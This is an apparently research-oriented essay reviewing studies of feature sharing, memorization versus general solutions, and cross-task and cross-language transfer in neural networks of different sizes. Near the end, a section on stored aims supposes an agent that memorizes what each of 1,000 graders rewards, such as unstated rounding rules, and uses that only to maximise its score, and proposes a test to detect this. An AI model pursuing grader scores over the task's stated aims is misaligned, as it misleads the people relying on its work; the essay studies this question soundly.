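The oldest result about very wide networks seems to show that they stop sharing features across tasks. In the 1990s, Radford Neal studied networks with random weights as the number of hidden units goes to infinity. *Statistical Physics of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) restates his conclusion that training one such network with two outputs is no different from training two separate networks on the same data.

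In an infinitely wide network, each output is a sum of many small random contributions, one from each hidden unit, so by the central limit theorem it follows a normal distribution. The two outputs use the same units but have independent random weights on them, so they are uncorrelated. Because they are also jointly normal, they are independent, and evidence about one task doesn't help predict the other. In a narrower network, the outputs are still linked because hidden units that happen to respond strongly to an input are likely to make both outputs large, whatever their signs. With infinitely many units, these chance differences average out.

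Neal's argument concerned Bayesian learning, which averages over all parameter settings, weighted by how well they fit the data. Roberts, Yaida and Hanin extend the conclusion to gradient-based training in *The Principles of Deep Learning Theory* (2021). They also show that networks of finite width do learn features and that their outputs are linked, so on this account more width weakens sharing.

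Heiss and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion for networks that minimise training error plus a weight decay penalty. By their definition, a model cannot benefit from learning several tasks together if what it learns about each task stays the same when the data for all the others is deleted. They construct a case where deleting that data changes what the network learns. Each input consists of two numbers, x₁ and x₂. The first task has six examples, and the answer is always x₂. The second task has four examples, in which x₂ is always twice x₁ and the answer is half of x₂, so the answer can be computed from either number or from both. Trained on the second task alone, an optimal network with very light weight decay learns (x₁ + 2x₂)/5. Trained on both tasks, it learns x₂/2 for the second, because it already uses x₂ for the first and reusing it adds less to the penalty. The difference remains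 in the limit of infinite width.

Neal's result is compatible with this one. Neal averages over the functions that random networks compute, whereas weight decay selects a single setting with small weights, which can be very unusual among random settings. One argument holds that networks learn simple solutions because more parameter settings produce them, but in an infinitely wide network with the standard scaling, this gives no reason to share features between outputs. The reason has to come from something else, such as weight decay or small starting weights.

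The benefit also depends on the exact form of the penalty. Heiss and colleagues note that a slightly different penalty, which Parhi and Nowak studied, would remove the benefit in networks with one hidden layer. The theorems of Heiss and colleagues also describe the best possible solution, which gradient descent may not find.

Real networks seem to be some way from the limit in which outputs decouple. Aitchison (2020), in *Why bigger is not always better*, found that the representations in trained ResNets were much closer to the theoretical prediction for finite networks that learn features than to the prediction for the corresponding infinite network.

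### Experiments with known features

Lippl and Lindsey tested their theory by training networks to imitate "teachers", small fixed networks whose features they had chosen, so they could control exactly which features two tasks shared. The teachers used up to six features per task, while the networks learning from them had 1,000 hidden units. The auxiliary task had 1,024 training examples, and the researchers varied the number for the main task.

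When both tasks used the same six features, networks trained on both made smaller errors on the main task than networks trained on it alone, even though they had enough spare units to learn every feature many times over. When the tasks shared only some of their features, joint training still did better than training on the main task alone. It also did better than learning the auxiliary task first, freezing the features and training only new output weights. The networks were therefore reusing the shared features and learning a few new ones. A larger test with 40 features and 8,192 auxiliary examples gave similar results.

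These experiments show reuse in networks with plenty of spare capacity, but the networks all had the same width, so the experiments don't test whether the pressure to reuse features stays constant as networks grow. Results on photographs were mixed. The researchers used two randomly chosen categories for the main task and 98 others for the auxiliary task. Joint training helped ResNet-18 learn from fewer examples, but it did not similarly help a Vision Transformer, a newer design closer to that of language models.

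### Reuse against sparsity

The group lasso encourages a task to reuse features and also to rely on few of them, but it can't do both at full strength for the same feature. If the auxiliary task has a weight a on a feature, then giving the main task a weight m on it adds

√(a² + m²) − a

to the penalty, again leaving out the factor of 2. When a is 0, a weight of 1 costs 1, and splitting it into two weights of 0.5 on two new features also costs 1. When a is 10, a weight of 1 costs about 0.05, but two weights of 0.5 on two such features cost only 0.025 in total. Popular features are cheap, and it is cheaper still to spread the weight over several of them.

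Lippl and Lindsey prove that this trade-off is exact. They measure the percentage change in the cost when m alone rises by 1%, and when a alone does. For small changes, the two percentages always add up to 1, because the cost scales in proportion to the weights, so doubling both doubles it. The percentages are 1 and 0 for a new feature, and approach 2 and −1 for a heavily used one.

### Training on one task after another

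Language models learn from text first (pretraining) and from narrower tasks afterwards (finetuning). Lippl and Lindsey find that this order changes how features are reused. In their linear networks, gradient descent on the second task behaves as if it minimised a penalty that depends on what the network learned from the first task.

The pull toward old features can be much stronger than in joint training. Suppose the new output weights start at 0.001. The paper's formula then gives a penalty of about 27 for a weight of 1 on a feature that pretraining never used, and about 0.93 for the same weight on a feature that pretraining used with strength 1. The penalty for the new feature is 29 times as large, compared with only about 2.4 times as large in joint training.

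Finetuning can also lead a network to rely on a small subset of the features it already has, a regime that Lippl and Lindsey call nested feature selection. This helped most when the main task needed only some of the auxiliary task's features. Joint training led to this regime only under much narrower conditions. Finetuning could also turn an old feature into a slightly different one, whereas joint training had to learn a separate unit for the new feature. When the two tasks' features were similar but not identical, finetuned networks outperformed those trained on the main task alone, while jointly trained networks did so only when examples were scarce.

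Shrinking all of ResNet-18's weights after pretraining improved its accuracy on the main task, and its finetuned representations then used fewer dimensions, nearly all of them inherited from pretraining. The Vision Transformer showed this pattern without rescaling, and shrinking or enlarging its weights made it worse.

If RL works similarly, a model would mostly build on concepts from pretraining instead of forming new ones for each environment. Those concepts could include one of what graders want, if the model has it. But these experiments didn't use RL, and their tasks had known correct answers.

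### Sharing among many tasks

The penalty as a whole encourages sharing, but when there are many tasks, it acts on each task's weight almost like a penalty on the squared weight. Suppose 1,000 tasks each have a weight of 1 on the same feature. The last task's weight adds about 0.016 to the penalty. If that weight were 2, it would add about 0.063, four times as much.

*The Effects of Multi-Task Learning on ReLU Neural Network Functions* (Nakhleh, Shenouda and Nowak, 2024) turns this observation into a theorem. When there are many tasks, the solution for each one is nearly that of a kernel method, an older technique that combines a fixed set of features while keeping the squared weights small. The bound on the gap between the two solutions shrinks with the fourth root of the number of tasks, so halving the bound takes 16 times as many tasks. For any single task, the network resembles a lazy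 one, but all the tasks shaped its features together.

Nakhleh and colleagues also find that tasks can share hidden units even when the tasks are unrelated. When the input is a single number and all tasks have the same training inputs, the best network almost always joins each task's data points with straight lines. Because the lines bend at those shared inputs, every task can use the same units. As an illustration, they trained networks to fit five points, and the curves varied with the networks' random starting weights. When they added a second task with random labels, every network learned the same straight-line solution. Random labels have no structure to learn, so shared units are not evidence that two tasks require the same skill or the same goal.

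Adding tasks can also use up capacity that looked spare. As a model gains parameters, its error on new examples often falls, rises to a peak near the point where the model has just enough parameters to fit its training data, and then falls again. This pattern is called double descent. *Asymptotic Behavior of Multi–Task Learning* (Alrashdi, Dhifallah and Sifaou, 2026) analyses how training on several tasks affects the peak. Each task in the analysis has its own linear model, and a penalty pulls the models toward their average.

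For a single task with 1,000 examples, the peak in the regression model comes at about 1,000 parameters. With three such tasks, it moves toward 3,000 as each task's model is pulled more strongly toward their average. This makes sense because three tightly linked models act like one model that has to fit 3,000 examples. A model that is overparameterized for each task separately may therefore not be for all of them together. Combining many related tasks also shrank or removed the peak.

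The benefit depended on how similar the tasks were. With many tasks, the joint penalty acts on each one like an ordinary penalty on squared weights plus a reward for agreeing with the true pattern behind the data. When the tasks are completely unrelated, only the ordinary penalty remains. In a test with four classification tasks, separate training did better than joint training when similarity was low. Alrashdi and colleagues' analysis describes the effects of sharing, but because they chose a penalty that ties the tasks together, it doesn't show whether a network would start to share by itself.

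### The same features for opposite aims

These results may not apply directly to language models, because the theory gives each task its own output, while a language model uses the same outputs for every task and uses the context to tell tasks apart. Most of the proofs also concern networks with one hidden layer. Heiss and colleagues argue that deeper networks share more, and that they can share some features among all tasks and others only within a group of tasks. An agent might then have one set of features for all its coding tasks and another for its office work.

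The group lasso penalty also doesn't depend on the signs of the weights. If one task has a weight of 1 on a feature and another has a weight of −1, the penalty for the pair is still √2, because the weights are squared. The pressure to share features is therefore just as strong when two tasks have opposite aims, like those of the two chess players in the earlier example.

Reusing features would favour a shared goal if the tasks needed the same features to identify success. Suppose that, in all 1,000 tasks, the agent has to work out what its instructions require. In the earlier example, the total is about 32 if the network computes this once, compared with 1,000 for separate copies. But if success means passing tests in one task, a zero balance in another and matching dates in a third, and recognising each takes a different feature, the tasks have no such features in common. The total for a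 thousand of these features is 1,000 whether they are in one network or in a thousand separate ones.

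## Does extra capacity favour memorized task rules or general ones?

A network that shares features across its tasks may still memorize a separate answer for each one. Researchers have built experiments in which a network can fit its training data either by memorizing the tasks or by learning a general method, and they test it on new tasks to see which it did. In most of these experiments, adding parameters without changing the data makes memorization easier or faster, and adding more varied data has the opposite effect.

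### Storing regression tasks

In-context regression is the standard example. Each task is a hidden list of eight weights. The network receives a sequence of 16 examples, each consisting of eight numbers and their weighted sum plus some noise. It predicts each sum from that example's eight numbers and the examples before it, so it has to infer the weights.

Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, trained transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, on a fixed number of such lists. They then compared the networks with two ideal predictors. One stores every list from training and averages them, favouring those that better fit the examples seen so far. The other is ridge regression, a standard statistical method that works for any list of weights without storing any.

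In a simplified case, each task has a single weight, training used only two tasks, with weights 1 and −1, and the noise has a variance of 0.25. In a new task, the first input is 1 and the answer is 0.5. The storing predictor assigns 98% probability to a weight of 1, so it estimates the weight as 0.96. Ridge regression divides Σxy by Σx² + 0.25, which gives 0.4. If the true weight is 0.5, more examples bring the ridge estimate closer to 0.5 but push the storing predictor's estimate closer to 1.

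The storing predictor has the lowest possible error on the training tasks because it uses the fact that no other tasks occur. The networks behaved like this predictor with up to about 64 tasks and moved toward ridge regression with more. Raventós and colleagues found a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. Below it, more training data from the same tasks pushed the network toward the storing predictor, and above it, toward ridge regression, even though the storing predictor would have had a lower training error.

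That threshold was for a network with eight layers. The threshold for a network with four layers and half the width was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Making the smaller network wider or deeper raised its threshold, but widening the larger one had no effect. Extra capacity therefore favoured memorization only up to a point. Stronger weight decay lowered the threshold.

Limited capacity may not explain why the networks stopped storing tasks. The larger network has about 1.6 million parameters by a standard estimate, while 32,768 tasks with eight weights each amount to only 262,144 numbers. Raventós and colleagues also tested a predictor that stores each task only approximately, as a network short of capacity might, and the trained networks did better than it on new tasks.

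### General first, stored later

In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025), Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues repeated the regression experiment and added two others, one in which networks estimate the mix of balls in an urn and one in which they classify items from labelled examples. In all three, networks trained on an intermediate number of tasks first behaved like the general predictor and later like the one that memorizes the training tasks.

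They explain this as a trade-off between simplicity and accuracy, similar to the one in singular learning theory. After N training steps, the log-odds in favour of the storing predictor are

η = γ N^(1−α) ΔL − (K_M^β − K_G^β) log 2

Here ΔL is how much lower the storing predictor's average loss is than the general predictor's. K_M and K_G are the description lengths of the storing and general predictors. The researchers estimated these lengths by compressing the code and data each predictor needs, and they chose α, β and γ to fit the networks' behaviour.

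Early in training, the difference in description length dominates and favours the general predictor. The memorizing predictor's advantage in accuracy grows with N and eventually outweighs that difference. More tasks make K_M larger, which delays the switch. With just these three fitted numbers, the formula closely matched the networks' predictions, including in conditions left out of the fit.

The exponent β sets how heavily description length counts. When Wurgaft and colleagues widened the part of the transformer that processes each token separately, the networks stored more, and the fitted β fell exponentially with width. Small changes in β can have a large effect. If the storing predictor takes 10,000 bits, the general one takes 1,000, and α is 0.5, then lowering β from 0.5 to 0.4 reduces K_M^β − K_G^β from about 68 to 24, and the switch to storage comes about eight times sooner.

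The preference for short solutions was weaker in the wider networks, whereas it would have been equally strong at any size if each extra bit halved a solution's odds. This weakening is some of the most direct evidence for the view that spare capacity lets separate rules survive. However, β is only an indirect estimate of the preference, obtained by fitting a formula. Wurgaft and colleagues also acknowledge that they assume a very simple relation between a predictor's compressed length and how hard the predictor is for a transformer to implement.

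Researchers disagree about whether training on enough tasks can make the general method permanent. Raventós and colleagues found that networks above the threshold kept approaching ridge regression, the general method, even when the small network trained four times as long. Wurgaft and colleagues instead saw networks drift slowly toward memorizing the training tasks, even when there were many. In their account, more tasks only delay the switch, though the delay grows faster than the number of tasks and could become infinite if the two methods gave nearly identical answers.

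Two theoretical papers also differ on whether the general solution lasts. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (2026) analyses documents generated from hidden topics. With enough topics, the general solution comes first and a specialized one later replaces it. The more topics there are, the longer the general solution lasts. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) hypothesizes that above a critical level of diversity, a transformer keeps the general solution and never memorizes. In practice, a long enough delay before specialization would have the same effect, because developers stop training at some point.

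Extra layers don't seem to make up for a lack of variety in the training data. In *Facts in Stats* (2025), data diversity affected models with 1, 4 and 10 layers in the same way. The deeper models learned faster, but when facts had appeared in very few kinds of context, models of every depth failed to recall them in new contexts.

### The cost of memorizing

Networks sometimes memorize their training data and learn the general method much later, which researchers call grokking. The usual example is modular addition, in which a network adds two whole numbers below 113 and gives the remainder after dividing by 113. The network may soon get all its training sums right but fail on sums it hasn't seen, then suddenly learn to solve those too after much more training.

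*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) explains this as a competition between two circuits, which are mechanisms inside the network that each compute an answer. One circuit memorizes the training sums and the other carries out a general method. A circuit is more efficient if it produces equally confident answers with smaller weights.

A memorizing circuit needs larger weights for each sum added to the training set, whereas the general circuit already handles new sums. The two are therefore equally efficient at some critical dataset size. For example, if memorizing took one unit of weight per 100 sums and the general method took 20 units in total, the critical size would be 2,000 sums. Above that size, weight decay gradually shifts weight to the general circuit, even though both circuits get every training sum right. The network memorizes first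 only because the general circuit is slower to learn.

Varma and colleagues measured separately how large a network's weights must be to memorize and to generalize. They trained some networks on random labels, which a network can only memorize, and others on so much data that the general circuit produced nearly all of their output. The memorizing networks needed larger weights as the dataset grew, while the general ones did not.

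The theory also predicted an effect that nobody had reported. Varma and colleagues took networks that had learned the general method and continued training them on a small subset of the same sums. When the subset was smaller than a certain size, the networks went back to memorizing and failed on most other sums. The strength of weight decay made almost no difference to this threshold, as the theory predicts, because weight decay penalizes both circuits in the same way.

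This account depends on the size of the weights, not the number of parameters. Unused units add nothing to the penalty on the weights, as with the penalty that favours shared features. If the account is right, spare capacity alone wouldn't protect a memorized solution, but Varma and colleagues didn't test this by varying the size of their networks. Grokking also sometimes happens without weight decay, so another mechanism must contribute. Varma and colleagues also expect realistic tasks to involve many circuits of varying efficiency instead of two clearly different kinds.

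For the agent with 1,000 tasks, the critical size would be a number of tasks rather than examples, because one stored aim covers every example of a task.

### Larger networks memorize faster

Kataria (2026) later varied network size in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, training small networks on modular addition and division in 384 configurations. Networks learned the general method about 1.2 times sooner when their width doubled and about four times sooner when the share of the data used for training doubled. The width figure is uncertain because it comes from only three widths.

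Weight decay strongly affected whether the networks learned the general method. With strong weight decay nearly all did, but at the weakest setting fewer than 60% did within 150,000 steps. Kataria conjectures that a memorized solution is stable when weight decay is weak. By Varma and colleagues' account, weak weight decay should only slow the switch from a memorized solution to the general method, so the remaining networks might have switched with more training.

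Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, varied the width of small transformers from 10 to 1,000. They measured how long each network took to learn modular division well enough to solve new problems, and how long it took to memorize the same amount of random data. Larger networks were faster at both, but memorization time fell more steeply. By the fitted formulas, making a network ten times larger can cut memorization time from about 3,100 passes through the data to 21, while the time to learn the general method falls only about thirteenfold.

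The smallest networks that could learn the task learned the general method without memorizing first. Larger ones memorized the training answers and then generalized, a pattern called grokking. Some networks generalized immediately even though they had well over the capacity needed to memorize. For division modulo 113, the training answers contain about 43,000 bits, which a network with 55,000 parameters could store by Song and Ye's estimate. Consistent grokking began at roughly the size where memorizing became faster than learning the general method.

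More data also reduced the effect of size. On the three largest datasets Song and Ye tested, no network size memorized first in all ten runs. The larger networks that memorized first still learned the general method afterwards, so extra parameters in these experiments mainly changed the order in which the two solutions appeared.

Networks can also generalize before they memorize. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) studies networks that generate data by removing noise step by step. They first learned to produce valid new examples and then began to reproduce their training data. The widest network memorized more than 95% of the data within 4,000 passes, while a network one-sixteenth as wide had barely reached 10% after 100,000. Wider networks therefore had a shorter period in which they generalized without memorizing.

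Part of the reason may be that networks get better at memorizing. In *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers* (2026), transformers trained on random binary sequences memorized new ones faster as training went on, and this speedup was greater in larger models. But random sequences have no pattern to learn, so the experiment doesn't test what happens when a general rule is also available.

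### How much a network can store

*How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) measured capacity by training models on random strings. These strings have no pattern, so a model can predict them better than chance only by storing information about them. Storage levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter in models with 100,000 to 20 million parameters. Doubling the numerical precision of each parameter raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits.

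At that rate, a network with a billion parameters could store 3.6 billion bits, or 360,000 rules of 10,000 bits each (about 1,250 characters of plain text). Rules of that length are 100 times longer than the entries in the earlier example, but the agent's 1,000 tasks would still need only 10 million bits, less than 0.3% of the network's capacity. This agrees with Carlsmith's conclusion that goals take up very little of a large model.

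The figure depends on the kind of network and its training. Song and Ye measured only 0.785 bits per parameter in their transformers, which would reduce the number of rules to about 78,500, still far more than 1,000.

Morris and colleagues also trained models on ordinary text. The models memorized details of individual passages until they reached capacity. When the text exceeded that capacity, they memorized less about each passage and predicted new text better. The double-descent peak in error on new data came when the data began to exceed capacity. One explanation they offer is that a model without enough room to store passages separately has to share information between them.

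This supports the idea that a shortage of capacity forces a model to compress, and a larger model would need more data before it ran short. But the small networks in Song and Ye's experiments generalized despite having spare capacity, so a shortage may be one cause of general solutions without being necessary for them.

Large language models train on far more text than they can store. Morris and colleagues mention an 8-billion-parameter model trained on about 7 terabytes of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store 3.6 gigabytes, or about 1/2,000 of that amount. Storing a rule for a particular task, even a short one, therefore takes up capacity that the model could use for something else that improves its predictions.

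In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) trained networks on mixtures of common and rare regression tasks to study which information a network keeps when its capacity is limited. In their theory, a feature's usefulness is the frequency of its task multiplied by how much of the task's answers the feature accounts for. A network with room for N features keeps the N most useful.

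Suppose one task makes up 90% of training and its features have strengths of 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on, while a rare task makes up 1% and has one feature of strength 1. If a feature's usefulness is its task's frequency times its strength, the rare feature scores 0.01 and nine features of the common task score higher. A network will therefore keep the rare feature only if it has room for at least ten. Small networks learned a little about rare tasks each time they came up, but training on common tasks then overwrote it. Large networks had already learned the common tasks well, so further training on them changed little and the rare features survived.

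Huang and colleagues saw a similar pattern in language models with 4 million to 4 billion parameters, trained on ordinary text with some invented tasks added. Only the larger models learned the rare and complex tasks. This suggests that larger models can keep more specialized rules. But the regression tasks shared no features, so the networks could not have replaced several of them with one general solution.

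### Oversized models and reasoning

Storing facts can also interfere with reasoning from them. Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*, trained language models on facts such as who is whose father, then tested them on facts that follow from these but were missing from training, such as who is whose grandfather. The models had to pick the right answer from ten options without writing out any reasoning.

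On a real database of about 310,000 facts, training error fell steadily as the models got larger. After long training, however, error on the missing facts, which the models had to infer, fell with size up to a point and then rose.

Large models may still be able to learn the rules. When Wang and colleagues compared models at their best point in training instead of at the end, larger ones could match the smallest model that reached the best result. They did worse only when training continued long enough for them to overfit. The pattern was clearest when random numbers replaced the names of people, places and relations, and noisier with ordinary sentences.

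In artificial databases, the best model size grew with the number of people or things, relations and facts, but the number of logical rules had little effect. Wang and colleagues combined these properties into a measure of how much information a search through the database would involve, and found that the best size grew by about 124 parameters for each extra bit. That is about 0.008 bits per parameter, far below the 3.6 bits for storage, although the two figures measure different kinds of information.

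A model might therefore be large enough to store a set of facts but too small to reason from them reliably. At that size, adding parameters helps it learn the general method. Once the model can reason reliably, more parameters may only make overfitting easier.

### When more data makes a complex rule worthwhile

The digit experiments by Marty and colleagues show that a network can favour a general rule at an intermediate amount of data, then more specialized rules with more data. Each image came from one of several sources, which the watermark helped to identify. A network that recognised the source could use information specific to it, much as a model with a table of aims would recognise each task. The digit's shape was useful whatever the source, unlike the crude colour cue.

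In an invented example, these are the bits needed to describe each model and to correct its predictions:

| Cue | Bits to describe the model | Extra bits per example |
|---|---|---|
| Colour | 100 | 0.5 |
| Shape of the digit | 2,000 | 0.1 |
| Watermark and other cues | 20,000 | 0.01 |

Colour gives the shortest total description up to 4,750 examples. By then, shape has saved enough bits on predictions to make up for its extra 1,900 bits, and it remains best until 200,000 examples. Beyond that, using every cue is best. More data therefore favours the general rule first and then the source-specific one.

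Marty and colleagues estimated the actual description lengths of the solutions and predicted when networks would switch between cues. The predicted switch points correlated at 0.976 with those of the trained networks. Adding more watermark patterns made the specialized solution longer to describe and delayed the switch to it.

They varied the data but not the size of the network, though their way of estimating description length suggests how size could matter. They trained networks on growing amounts of data and added up the extra error the networks made before fully learning a cue, so a cue that a network learns quickly counts as simple. If a larger network learned watermarks from fewer examples, the specialized solution would count as simpler for that network and the switch would come sooner. This would fit the lower penalty on complexity that Wurgaft and colleagues found in wider networks.

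### The direction of the effect

| Experiment | What the researchers varied | Effect of more parameters |
|---|---|---|
| In-context regression, Raventós and colleagues | Number of tasks, width, depth, weight decay | Toward storage in the small network; widening the larger one had no effect |
| Urns, regression and classification, Wurgaft and colleagues | Number of tasks, training time, width | Toward storage |
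| Recall of facts in new contexts, *Facts in Stats* | Variety of contexts, depth | Faster learning, but no substitute for variety |
| Modular addition, Varma and colleagues | Amount of data, weight decay | Not tested |
| Modular addition and division, Kataria | Width, data, learning rate, weight decay | General method slightly sooner |
| Modular division, Song and Ye | Width, size of the problem | Storage first, then the general method |
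| Generating data, *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* | Width, training time | Storage sooner |
| Random strings and text, Morris and colleagues | Parameters, amount of data | More storage from the same data |
| Common and rare tasks, Huang and colleagues | Width, frequency and complexity of tasks | More rare tasks kept |
| Inferring missing facts, Wang and colleagues | Parameters, training time, structure of the facts | Better reasoning up to a point, then overfitting after long training |
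| Digits with several cues, Marty and colleagues | Amount of data, reliability and complexity of cues | Not tested |

None of these experiments supports the claim that extra parameters always push a network toward the general solution. Kataria's comes closest, but width had only a small effect. The strongest evidence that extra capacity favours memorized rules comes from Wurgaft and colleagues, who varied width directly in a setting where both solutions were available throughout training.

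### From stored tasks to stored aims

In the in-context experiments, models eventually switch to memorized solutions because these predict the training tasks more accurately. An agent may gain no such advantage from memorizing a separate goal for each task. If the instructions for each of the 1,000 tasks fully state what counts as success, an agent that reads them can score as well as one that has memorized the goal. In Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, ΔL, the difference in loss between the two strategies, would then be close to zero, and even a very large network might never switch to memorizing.

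Capacity to memorize task rules would help if, say, the grader for accounting tasks rewarded rounding to the nearest dollar but the instructions didn't mention it. The experiments suggest that a larger network would learn such exceptions sooner. More varied environments would add more exceptions, though they could also spread a general habit, as in the toy model of reinforcement learning.

An agent with a table of this kind could still have the same goal across its tasks. It might remember what each of 1,000 graders rewards and use that knowledge only to get a high score. The table would then be part of its world model. Researchers could test for this by telling the agent that the accounting grader now rewards exact figures. An agent seeking a high score would stop rounding, while one with a separate goal of rounding its accounts would keep rounding.

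## Do larger language models share more across tasks?

The experiments on memorized rules mostly used small networks and artificial tasks, so the researchers knew in advance what a general solution would look like. Nobody knows this for a language model that learns from ordinary text. Researchers have instead compared language models of different sizes by measuring how much training on one kind of material improves performance on another, and how often the same internal features are active on both kinds. Larger models share more by most of these measures, but the measures mainly track knowledge and skills rather than goals.

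### From English to Python

Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, pretrained models of many sizes on the same 24 billion characters of ordinary text and then finetuned them on Python code. They also trained models of the same sizes on the code alone. The benefit of pretraining is D_T, the number of extra characters of Python that a model trained only on code would have needed to do as well. When Python was scarce, the results fitted

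D_T = k · D_F^0.18 · N^0.38

where D_F is the number of characters of Python used in finetuning, N is the number of parameters (leaving out those that represent the vocabulary), and k is about 19,000.

By this formula, if a model with 40 million parameters gets 300,000 characters of Python, its pretraining is worth about 140 million more characters of Python. For a model ten times larger, it is worth about 340 million. Every size had the same pretraining text, so the difference comes from parameter count. When half of the pretraining text was code in other programming languages, k was about ten times higher, but the exponent on N stayed at 0.38.

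Small models with plenty of Python data were an exception. When pretrained, they did worse than models trained on Python from the start, an effect that Hernandez and colleagues call ossification. The researchers leave open whether it would also affect large models. They tested only transfer to Python and did not use RL. The preferred equation in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) uses the amounts of pretraining and finetuning data, but not parameter count.

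D_T counts anything from pretraining that helps predict code. Python files contain English words in comments and variable names, so some of the benefit may come from vocabulary and some from a grasp of logic, and the formula can't separate the two.

### Learning forty tasks or learning to follow instructions

Testing a model on new tasks is a more direct test of whether it has learned one general procedure or many separate ones. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) studied instruction tuning, which means finetuning a model on many tasks phrased as plain-English instructions. They tuned models of five sizes on about 40 tasks and tested them on kinds of task left out of the tuning, such as answering factual questions from memory. Tuning made the models with 68 billion and 137 billion parameters much better at the new tasks, but made those with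 422 million, 2 billion and 8 billion parameters worse.

Wei and colleagues suggest that learning the 40 tasks may have used up the smaller models' capacity, while the larger models had enough left to learn how to follow instructions in general. If so, the models needed spare capacity to generalize, which is the opposite of what we would expect if networks generalize because they lack capacity.

This explanation is doubtful if taken literally. The researchers used at most 30,000 examples per dataset and answers of at most 256 tokens. Storing every answer in full would take about 4.6 billion bits, roughly a sixth of the capacity of an 8-billion-parameter model by Morris and colleagues' estimate. But pretraining had probably filled most of that capacity already, so the new tasks may have overwritten more general abilities. The size at which tuning starts to help probably also depends on the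 training method, since developers now release instruction-tuned models with only 0.5 billion parameters.

The largest model's performance on new tasks also kept improving as the researchers increased the number of task groups from one to seven, although sentiment analysis added little. Models tuned on the same tasks without the instructions did much worse. This fits the idea that a general procedure is most useful when the context includes what each task requires.

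These results suggest that a larger version of the agent with 1,000 tasks would do better on a 1,001st task with clear instructions. That would be evidence for design B over a pure table, at least as the way the agent finds out what to do, but it would not show why the agent follows instructions.

### Languages competing for room

Languages are a convenient test of sharing because they differ in vocabulary and grammar but describe the same world. Developers have long known that adding languages can make a model worse at each one, which they call the curse of multilinguality. Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025), in *ATLAS*, measured this effect as part of a study with 774 training runs and models of 10 million to 8 billion parameters. For K languages with equal amounts of text, they fitted the error on each language as

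L = L∞ + A·K^0.11 / N^α + B·K^(−0.04) / D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of text per language, and the other symbols are constants. The positive exponent on K in the second term means that languages compete for parameters. The negative one in the third term means that a model needs less text per language when it learns more languages, so they also help each other.

A model needs about 1.4 times as many parameters and 2.74 times as much text in total to cover four times as many languages without getting worse at any of them. Separate models would need four times as much of both. By the formula behind these figures, going from one language to 50 takes only about 2.6 times as many parameters, so the languages must share a great deal.

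It is less clear whether larger models share more between languages. In the formula, going from one language to 50 raises the error caused by limited parameters by about 54% at every model size. That error shrinks as models grow, so the harm from extra languages shrinks too. This could be because larger models share more, or because they have enough room to keep the languages separate.

Experiments on pairs of languages help to separate these explanations. Longpre and colleagues measured how much text a model trained on an equal mix of two languages needed to match a model trained on only one of them. The transfer score is 0 if the bilingual model needed exactly twice as much text, as it would if the other language made no difference, and positive if the other language helped. For example, if the single-language model used 42 billion tokens and the bilingual model matched it after 63 billion,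 the score would be 0.5.

Scores rose with model size. For language pairs that interfered with each other in small models, such as English and Chinese, they rose toward zero, which could happen if larger models simply kept the languages apart. Scores also rose modestly for pairs that already helped each other, such as Spanish and Portuguese, moving further above zero. Keeping languages apart can't explain this second increase, because languages stored separately wouldn't help each other.

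Some of the transfer may also be shallow. In models with 2 billion parameters, the average score was −0.23 for pairs of languages with the same script and −0.39 for pairs with different scripts. Longpre and colleagues suggest that languages help each other largely through the pieces of words they share.

### Features shared between languages

Looking inside a model can show whether it shares more than spelling across languages. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku using a replacement model, an approximate copy built from features that people can often interpret. They gave the model paragraphs on many topics, along with French and Chinese translations, and recorded which features were active for each version. They measured the overlap between two versions by dividing the number of features active in both by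 the number active in either. If 100 features are active for the English text, 100 for the French and 40 for both, the overlap is 40/160, or 25%. As a baseline, they used unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Haiku as in a smaller model. The difference was especially large for English and Chinese and for French and Chinese. These pairs use different scripts, so common pieces of words are unlikely to explain it. Features in the middle layers were more often shared, while those near the input and output were mostly specific to one language.

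This is the most direct evidence that larger language models reuse more of their features, but it comes from only two models. They may also differ in their training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of parameter count. A larger model can also share a higher proportion of its features and still have more that it doesn't share. For example, a small model that shares 20% of its 1,000 features would have 800 unshared ones, while a large model that shares 45% of its 10,000 features would have 5,500.

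Other researchers have found similar sharing without comparing sizes. *Large Language Models Share Representations of Latent Grammatical Concepts* (2025) examined grammatical number, gender and tense in two models with 8 billion parameters each. Removing only the features that several languages shared reduced classifiers' accuracy on these concepts almost to chance. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025), Harrasse, Draye and colleagues trained models on different mixtures of languages. The models used very similar features across languages and produced language-specific output in their later layers.

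### Which training examples matter

Another approach is to ask which parts of the training data a model's answer depends on. Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, estimated how an answer would change if one more passage were added to the training data. If f is the log-probability of the answer and L is the model's error on the passage, the influence of the passage is approximately

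−∇f · H⁻¹∇L

Here ∇L is the direction in parameter space that increases the error on the passage fastest, so training on the passage moves the parameters the opposite way. H⁻¹ adjusts for how sharply the overall training error curves in each direction. The influence is large and positive if this adjusted move also makes the answer more likely.

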